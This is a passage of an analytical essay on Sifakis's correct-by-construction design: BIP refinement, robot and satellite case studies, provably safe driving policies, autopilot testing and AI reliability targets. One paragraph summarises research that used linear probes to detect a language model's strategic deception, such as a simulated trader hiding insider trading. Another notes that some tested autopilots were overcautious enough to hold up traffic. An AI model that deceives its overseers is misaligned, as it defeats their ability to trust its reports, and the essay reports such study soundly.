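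By 2013 he was less sure. He wrote in the monograph that failing to find more general conditions for robustness would support the thesis that "predictability boils down to determinism". This was a considerable concession, because engineers in other fields routinely analyse the best and worst cases and trust that everything in between is safe, and he could cite a proof of this only for deterministic systems.

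Later designs sacrifice less performance for determinism. FlexPRET, a processor from Lee's group at Berkeley, guarantees critical threads fixed shares of its cycles and lets other threads use any left over. Lingua Franca, a programming language Lee helped develop, gives every event a timestamp and makes components react in timestamp order, so the same timed inputs produce the same outputs even when parts of the program run in parallel. FlexPRET removes much of the objection about performance, because only the critical part of the system has to give up speed. Both still require engineers to adopt new hardware or a new way of programming, a requirement Sifakis had complained about.

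### Replacing joint actions with messages

In a BIP model, all participants in an interaction act at the same instant. On a single computer, a program called an engine can arrange this, because every component communicates only with the engine, which selects the next interaction. Separate computers can only send each other messages, so the designer needs a refinement, a more concrete model that preserves the chosen properties.

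The simplest refinement splits a joint action a of two components into four steps. The first component starts the action and sends a message, str(a). The second receives it, rcv(a), and acknowledges it, ack(a). The first then completes the action, cmp(a). The behaviour looks the same as before to an observer who ignores the first three steps and treats cmp(a) as a.

Sifakis requires three things of a refinement S′ of a system S:

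1. Every sequence of visible actions in S′ is also possible in S.
2. If S is free from deadlock, so is S′.
3. S′ still refines S when both are placed in the same larger system.

The four-step exchange satisfies the first two conditions for a pair of components but fails the third. The monograph's counterexample adds a third component, so that one component can perform a with one partner or b with the other. At the start, only the partner for b is ready, so b is the only possible action in the original model. In the refined model, the shared component can still send the message that starts a, because sending does not require any other component to be ready. It is then committed to a and cannot take part in b while it waits for an acknowledgement that its partner cannot give. The refined system can therefore block, although the original could not.

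The BIP tools avoid this by letting a component announce that it is ready without committing itself. *A Framework for Automated Distributed Implementation of Component-based Models*, by Bonakdarpour, Bozga and colleagues, describes how to convert a BIP model automatically into one that uses only sending and receiving of messages. The converted model has three layers. The bottom layer holds the original components, each of which now reports which actions it is ready for and waits to be told which to perform. The middle layer holds managers, each of which handles some of the interactions and checks whether all their participants are ready. The top layer settles conflicts between managers.

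In the counterexample, the shared component signals that it is ready for both a and b. The manager of a detects that a participant is missing and does nothing, while the manager of b detects that both participants are ready and signals them to proceed. If all three components were ready, the two managers might claim the shared component at the same time. To prevent this, they send requests to the top layer, which grants the component to only one of them. Verimag's *Model Transformation* lists three algorithms for this layer: a central arbiter, a token that passes between the managers, and a solution based on the dining philosophers problem.

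The designer chooses the algorithm and divides the interactions among managers. A single manager can settle every conflict by itself but has to handle all the interactions. Several managers can work in parallel but may need the top layer more often. According to the monograph, the transformations have been proved correct, but the proof treats the added messages as invisible, so it doesn't cover the delay they cause. The conversion starts from the complete list of interactions, so it can find the conflicts that the four-step exchange misses, but a designer who later adds an interaction has to convert the model again.

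Finally, the code generator produces a program for each processor. The programs communicate through network connections, shared memory or MPI, a standard for messages between parallel programs. Components that the designer mapped to the same processor are merged into one, which reduces the coordination needed while the system runs.

### A robot

The largest published trial described here used Dala, a mobile research robot at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse. Its software had modules for tasks such as reading the laser sensor and steering around obstacles. A separate, hand-written program checked requests to the modules and refused unsafe ones. In *Incremental Component-Based Construction and Verification of a Robotic System* (2008), Basu, Gallien and colleagues replaced part of this software with a BIP model.

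The team described the navigation module in most detail. It must not start driving towards a target before other services have set its speed, parameters and data source. In the BIP version, the interaction that starts the drive is possible only when those services report that they have finished. A model checker confirmed that the robot never starts driving before the speed is set. To check timing, the team added a component that counts the time the module's services use in each cycle and enters an error state if they overrun. The deadlock analysis found one suspicious state, which proved unreachable. The generated code ran in simulation and on the robot.

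By 2011 the model covered eight modules, with 268 basic components and 1,141 connectors. *Rigorous Component-Based System Design Using the BIP Framework* (Basu, Bensalem and colleagues, 2011) reports that D-Finder, the group's deadlock checker, found two real deadlocks, one in the navigation module and the other in a module that simulates communication with an orbiting spacecraft. The team corrected both. The navigation module had roughly 10¹⁴ possible states by the paper's estimate. Checking it took a little over eight minutes, and each of the others took less than ten. When the team injected faults, the BIP engine stopped the robot from entering unsafe states.

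These results are useful because the checker found errors in software for a working robot. But the team checked the modules one at a time and then one combination of three, which does not rule out a deadlock in the whole robot. The model's 37,294 lines of BIP also called about 280,000 lines of existing C and C++, and a proof about coordination does not show that this code maps obstacles correctly. Neither paper compares the BIP version's running time with the original's or reports how many hours the conversion took.

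### Two satellites

CubETH was a Swiss project for a very small satellite to demonstrate navigation technology. Its team first designed the control logic in BIP without a list of requirements. In *Architecture-based Design*, Mavridou, Stachtiari and colleagues (2016) then rebuilt the part that handles commands and data. They turned recurring patterns in the first version into nine reusable architecture styles, for purposes such as mutual exclusion and reporting failures. Applying 27 architectures to 22 components gave a model with 49 components and 155 connectors.

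D-Finder showed that the model was free from deadlock. The team then used the model checker nuXmv to test whether the architectures enforced their properties. nuXmv ran out of memory after four days on the complete model, but it was checking more than deadlock, so this is not a direct comparison of the two tools. The team then cut the model into nine subsystems, each with at most 77,274 reachable states, and nuXmv confirmed all 38 properties. The result carries over to the whole model because each property concerns every possible run, and cutting connections can only add runs.

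*Early Validation of System Requirements and Design Through Correctness-by-Construction* (Stachtiari, Mavridou and colleagues, 2018) gives the best evidence on human effort. An engineer wrote CubETH's 38 requirements using standard sentence templates, and a tool derived 57 formal properties from them. Architectures enforced 47 of these properties, and the engineer confirmed the other ten by inspection. Writing the requirements took eight hours, the initial design took five, and applying the architectures took three. D-Finder then checked the model for deadlocks in 12 seconds.

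The 16 hours of work depended on earlier preparation. The engineer already knew the tools well, and developing the set of styles had taken about a month. The proportion of enforced properties, 82%, also looks better than it should, because the team had derived its styles partly from CubETH itself. In a second trial, which used 29 requirements for an Earth observation satellite, architectures enforced 34 of 58 properties, or 59%, and the team had to add a new style to manage priorities. The 59% figure is probably a better guide to what a new project could expect, but the requirements and the model are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

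The satellite models also left out much of what makes the second half of the process difficult. They omitted data passing between components, because it can greatly increase the computation needed for verification, and Mavridou and colleagues left real-time systems for future work. The earlier CubETH code did run on the satellite's computer. Ivanov and Bliudze (2020) write in *Robust Software Development for University-Built Satellites* that this proved the approach feasible but "exposed a number of problems". They next aimed to create a graphical tool to make BIP code easier to produce.

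### Adoption

Developers of BIP took part in all these trials, usually with university partners and public money. European research programmes supported the decoder work and the later robot work, and the European Space Agency partly funded the satellite studies. The trials show that BIP's developers can make the method work on real software, but are weaker evidence of what an ordinary engineering team would achieve.

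Stachtiari and colleagues wrote that significant challenges remained before industry could adopt their process. Members of a large team would have to agree on the exact meaning of every term in the requirements. When a property fails, engineers have to find the responsible part of a large model, which they may struggle to read at all. By contrast, aircraft makers were already using Lustre.

In a 2015 lecture, Sifakis put the cost of verifying high-assurance software at about $1,000 per line. Correctness by construction is supposed to avoid much of that cost, but the robot and satellite studies cannot show how much, because no second team built the same software conventionally. The studies also do not test the method at the scale of a car's networked control units.

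## Applying the method to systems that contain AI

In 2011 Sifakis presented adaptive control as an alternative to artificial intelligence. He wrote that the old vision of AI assumed people could describe human intelligence precisely enough for a machine to match it, and he included AI in his list of hyped breakthroughs. He believed that computers would never close the gap with living organisms, which compute robustly, adapt to change and form concepts. By 2013 he said only that the gap would be hard to close. Much of his later work concerns machines meant to have some of these abilities, and their design grew out of the adaptive controller.

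### From controller to agent

The controller's three functions were learning, objective management and planning. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, extended this scheme to agents, components that perceive their environment, choose goals and act to achieve them. An agent has five functions:

- Perception turns raw sensor data into recognised objects, such as a car 40 metres ahead.
- Reflection uses those objects to keep a model of the surroundings up to date.
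- Goal management chooses among the agent's goals.
- Planning computes actions that achieve the chosen goals.
- Self-adaptation changes the goals and the estimates as circumstances change.

A thermostat needs none of these, because its readings require no interpretation and its rule never changes. A chess robot has to read the board and plan, but its surroundings are predictable, whereas a driverless car needs all five.

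Planning resembles a game in which the agent controls some actions, such as braking, and the environment controls others, such as a pedestrian stepping out. A planner looks for a set of safe states that no environment action can take the agent out of, and within which the agent can reach its target. Algorithms can find the largest such set in a finite model. A car's surroundings are too complex for that, so its planner looks only a limited distance ahead.

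Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, rearranged the agent around a knowledge base, an explicit store of its goals, abilities, norms and values. One module handles perception, and a reactive module predicts what may happen and plans a response. A proactive module monitors the agent itself and, for example, sets a goal of recharging when the battery falls below 15%. Norms are the biggest addition. They let the agent distinguish what it cannot do, such as driving through a wall, from what it is not allowed to do, such as driving through a red light.

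### What breaks when a component is learned

A neural network gets its behaviour from training examples instead of written rules. In 2018 Sifakis wrote that engineers should treat such components as black boxes. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) describe three problems with these components in *Autonomics*. First, engineers have no written requirement to work from. If a switch must close at 80 degrees, they can build it in several ways and test each against that requirement, but if they train a network on examples of overheating, they have no such requirement before training or during testing. Second, they cannot break the network into parts with understandable jobs and verify each separately. Third, they cannot tell when they have tested enough. Testers of ordinary software can count the lines or branches they have exercised, but Sifakis sees no comparable measure for a network.

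The missing specification is only partly a result of learning. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Harel and his co-authors concede that many of the difficulties they describe would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning. Someone would still have to specify what a cleaning robot should do about the fragile objects in its way.

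Their remedy is to divide the work between learned components and explicit rules or models. For example, a learned component reads speed-limit signs, and an explicit rule keeps the car below the limit. A model-based component can keep the car in its lane on a clean, well-marked motorway, but a learned one is probably better on a road covered in sand. The designers must also choose a method for detecting the sand.

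The 2026 architecture handles a red light similarly. The perception module identifies the colour, estimates the distance and checks that the car is approaching a junction. The reactive module looks up the traffic rules and the car's braking ability, rules out driving on, and plans a smooth stop. If the perception module mistakenly reports green, the car will drive through even if every later step is correct. The consistency checks may catch a pedestrian reported in an impossible place, but this error is harder to catch because a green light is as plausible as a red one.

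In 2018 Sifakis proposed dealing with this in two steps. Designers first prove the agent safe on the assumption that its perception is flawless, then add ways to detect, isolate and recover from violations of that assumption. Detection is the hardest part, because a misread light triggers no alarm. He acknowledged then that rigorous design flows for autonomous systems were still far off. Eight years later he still described explicit knowledge as only a possible way to make up for weak safety guarantees. Neither paper reports an implementation of its architecture.

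### A driving policy with a proof

The explicit half of the design is further along. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reduce driving to three kinds of situation: following a road, merging into traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. At a merge or crossing, the car approaches slowly enough to stop, and proceeds only when a clearance condition holds. At a give-way sign the condition is

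V·t + B(V) ≤ d.

Here V is the speed limit on the main road, t is the time the car needs to clear the junction, B(V) is the distance a vehicle needs to stop from speed V, and d is the distance from the nearest approaching vehicle to the crossing point. The approaching vehicle can then drive at the speed limit the whole time the car is crossing and still have room to stop.

Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), crossing takes 4 seconds, and vehicles brake at 3.4 metres per second squared. An approaching vehicle travelling at the limit covers 56 metres during the crossing and needs 28 more to stop, so the car may go if that vehicle is at least 84 metres away. If the road looks empty, the policy requires the car to act as if a vehicle were at the edge of view, travelling at the limit. If a hedge cut the view to 60 metres, the car would have to wait for as long as the hedge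 was in the way.

The proof gives each vehicle a free space, a stretch of its route that no other vehicle may use. Bozga and Sifakis show that every vehicle can always stop within its own free space and that free spaces never overlap, so vehicles do not collide however many there are. If vehicles drive safely in each kind of situation, and the transitions between situations meet certain conditions, then they drive safely for the whole journey. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes an earlier scheme in which a central program allotted the free spaces. In the 2024 version, each vehicle works out its own free space from the traffic rules.

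Both schemes use assume/guarantee reasoning, which Sifakis judged unproductive in 2013. It works here because traffic law already splits the requirement on the whole system into duties for each driver.

The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- A separate perception module supplies a correct map of the surroundings.
- Other vehicles obey the traffic rules, including the speed limit.
- The braking distance from every speed is known.
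- Junctions are far enough apart that a car never has two in view ahead.
- The car's view never shrinks as it moves forward.

Bozga and Sifakis call the last two assumptions mild, but fog or a lorry pulling in ahead can reduce visibility. The assumption about speed matters more. In the example above, a vehicle travelling at 70 km/h would cover 78 of the 84 metres during the crossing, leaving only six of the 56 metres it would need to stop. The model contains only vehicles and signals, so it doesn't cover pedestrians.

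A proof of safety does not ensure that traffic moves, either. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis blocked roads. Sifakis cites this as a case in which each vehicle correctly followed its program but the fleet caused a jam. His own policy would not have helped, because its traffic lights can only be red, yellow or green, and a car may proceed only on green. At a dark light, the cars would be safe but stuck, like the lift at the top floor.

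### Testing four autopilots

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the same analysis to test four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones that come with the simulators Carla and LGSVL. One program generates the starting positions and speeds, a simulator runs the scenario, and a third program checks the result for accidents and broken traffic rules. The generator is designed to produce critical cases, in which a safe manoeuvre is only just possible, so any failure is avoidable. At the junction described above, the approaching vehicle would be exactly 84 metres away. Random simulation would rarely produce such a case.

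The tests exposed major defects in all four autopilots, including accidents, software failures and traffic violations. The accidents happened mainly because an autopilot overestimated what the car could do when it switched from approaching a junction to crossing it. Some autopilots were also so cautious that they would hold up traffic.

Li and colleagues kept the number of tests manageable by assuming that an autopilot that passes a critical test will also pass easier ones. In 2026 Sifakis cited their study as evidence that this assumption is false. An autopilot that copes with a hard scenario may fail after testers remove some of the other vehicles or increase the distances. He concluded that AI driving agents are not rational. If he is right, a failure in a critical test still reveals a defect, but a pass is only weak evidence about other scenarios, so testers can skip far fewer of them.

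The study is weaker evidence about AI than he suggests. According to Bozga and Sifakis, designs such as Apollo and Autoware generally use neural networks for perception and prediction, and conventional engineering for planning and control. The simulator also gives each autopilot a description of its surroundings. Misjudging whether there is time to cross therefore looks more like a planning error than a perception error, and planning is the part Sifakis wants engineers to write explicitly. Conventional systems can also fail when their task gets easier, as when a faster job caused a missed deadline in the timing anomaly. The tests support his case for designing planners rigorously but do not show that learning caused the failures.

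### What an agent knows

Sifakis argues that an AI agent needs more than good behaviour to be trustworthy. Behavioural properties, such as never entering a dangerous state, concern only what goes into a system and what comes out. Cognitive properties also depend on what the agent knows and how it decides. For example, an agent x is dishonest if

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p),

which means that x asserts p and knows that p is false. An agent that claims the Earth is flat may be lying or ignorant, and its words alone do not settle which. *Autonomics* has a physical version of the problem. If a delivery robot drives between two posts that are barely far enough apart, it may have measured the gap correctly, or it may have failed to recognise the posts.

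An inspector could look up whether an explicit knowledge base contains ¬p. Irresponsibility could be checked in the same way, since an agent acts irresponsibly if it does something that it knows its norms prohibit. Sifakis adds that an agent that does not know of the prohibition is not responsible for breaking it. This would be a poor rule for certifying cars, because a manufacturer could make its cars blameless by leaving out the traffic law, even though the omission would be a safety defect. The definition of dishonesty has a similar weakness. If a language model writes the agent's statements, it may assert p without consulting the entry for ¬p, and the definition would count this failure to look up ¬p as a lie.

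Sifakis complains that research on "responsible AI" judges cognitive properties by behaviour, because current systems give no access to their knowledge. This fairly describes benchmarks that score a model's answers, but other researchers have gained partial access to models' internal states. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the classifiers caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in tests that included a simulated trader hiding insider trading. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. The classifiers also provide only a statistical signal of deception, which is much less than a readable list of what the model knows, so Sifakis is right that nobody can yet evaluate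 his formula for such a system.

Sifakis also relies on behaviour himself when he cites the simulated driving tests to show that AI agents lack rationality, which he classes as a cognitive property. Behaviour can evidently show that a system lacks such a property, even if it cannot prove that the system has it.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Sifakis illustrates the unreliability of AI with a telephone customer who asks a company to check a ringtone service and switch it on. A language model has to translate the request into database queries, and he puts its accuracy at less than 90%. If each query succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance that ten in a row succeed is

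0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The arithmetic is right only if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. If the model misreads one customer in ten and handles every query from the others correctly, nine requests in ten succeed, however many queries each one needs. If a checker spots every failed query and the model gets one fresh attempt, each query succeeds with probability 0.99 and ten in a row succeed with probability 0.90. A second retry raises the probability for all ten to 0.99. But it is hard to build a checker that spots every failure, because a query can run without crashing and still change the wrong customer's ringtone.

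For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis wants no more than about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in roughly 11,000 years of operation. The ringtone service doesn't need to meet this target because it is what he used to call a best-effort system. He says AI components cannot currently meet it. Human drivers don't meet it either. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, which at an average of 30 miles per hour is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 36 times the target.

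Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the taxi company Waymo, found that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than human drivers. At 20 miles per hour, that distance takes 2.8 million hours, while Sifakis's target rate allows one failure per 100 million hours on average. The study is therefore good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, but it doesn't provide evidence that they meet his target.

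Li and colleagues object that comparisons with people can hide situations that a human driver would handle but the autopilot does not. The San Francisco power cut may have been one. Sifakis goes further, calling the argument that AI is "good enough" a dangerous lure. He writes that nobody should deploy a system where trust is essential unless they can verify the cognitive properties that trust requires. Applied to taxis, this rule would keep human drivers even where they injure more people than the software does.

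Sifakis's account of what agents can do has become outdated faster. He describes them as able to book a restaurant table or summarise a document. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. On METR's software tasks, this length has been doubling within months.

A success rate of one half is far from his target. Suppose that a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. If the chance of failure were constant over a task, it would be about 3% per hour, which is about 3 million times too high. The length of task that the model completes half the time would have to double more than 21 times to meet the target. This estimate is crude, because an hour of human work on a programming task is not equivalent to an hour of running a power grid,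 and most failed programming tasks harm nobody.

Sifakis also cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner's reasons are rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Only the last directly concerns trustworthiness.

### Proofs written by AI

AI also bears on a premise of rigorous system design, that verification costs too much. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years, but language models can now write machine-checkable proofs. The more of this work they take over, the less likely it is that high-assurance software will still cost $1,000 per line, the figure Sifakis gave in 2015. A lower cost would reduce the cost advantage he claimed for correctness by construction.

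This works even if the model is unreliable, because a proof checker, which is a conventional program, accepts or rejects each proof. A bad attempt wastes time but gives no false guarantee. The calculation about ten queries doesn't cover models whose output is checked this way.

Making proofs easier to produce does not remove the other two obstacles to verification, incomplete requirements and unfaithful models. For example, almost every program should be free of crashes caused by memory errors, so nobody has to discover that requirement by talking to customers or imagining traffic situations. A proof that a program meets it does not cover how long the code takes to run. Nobody can prove that a network recognises pedestrians until someone defines what counts as recognising one.

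Proofs that take little effort to produce could be most useful to Sifakis for the ordinary code that his models call but do not describe, such as the C and C++ behind the BIP model of the robot Dala.
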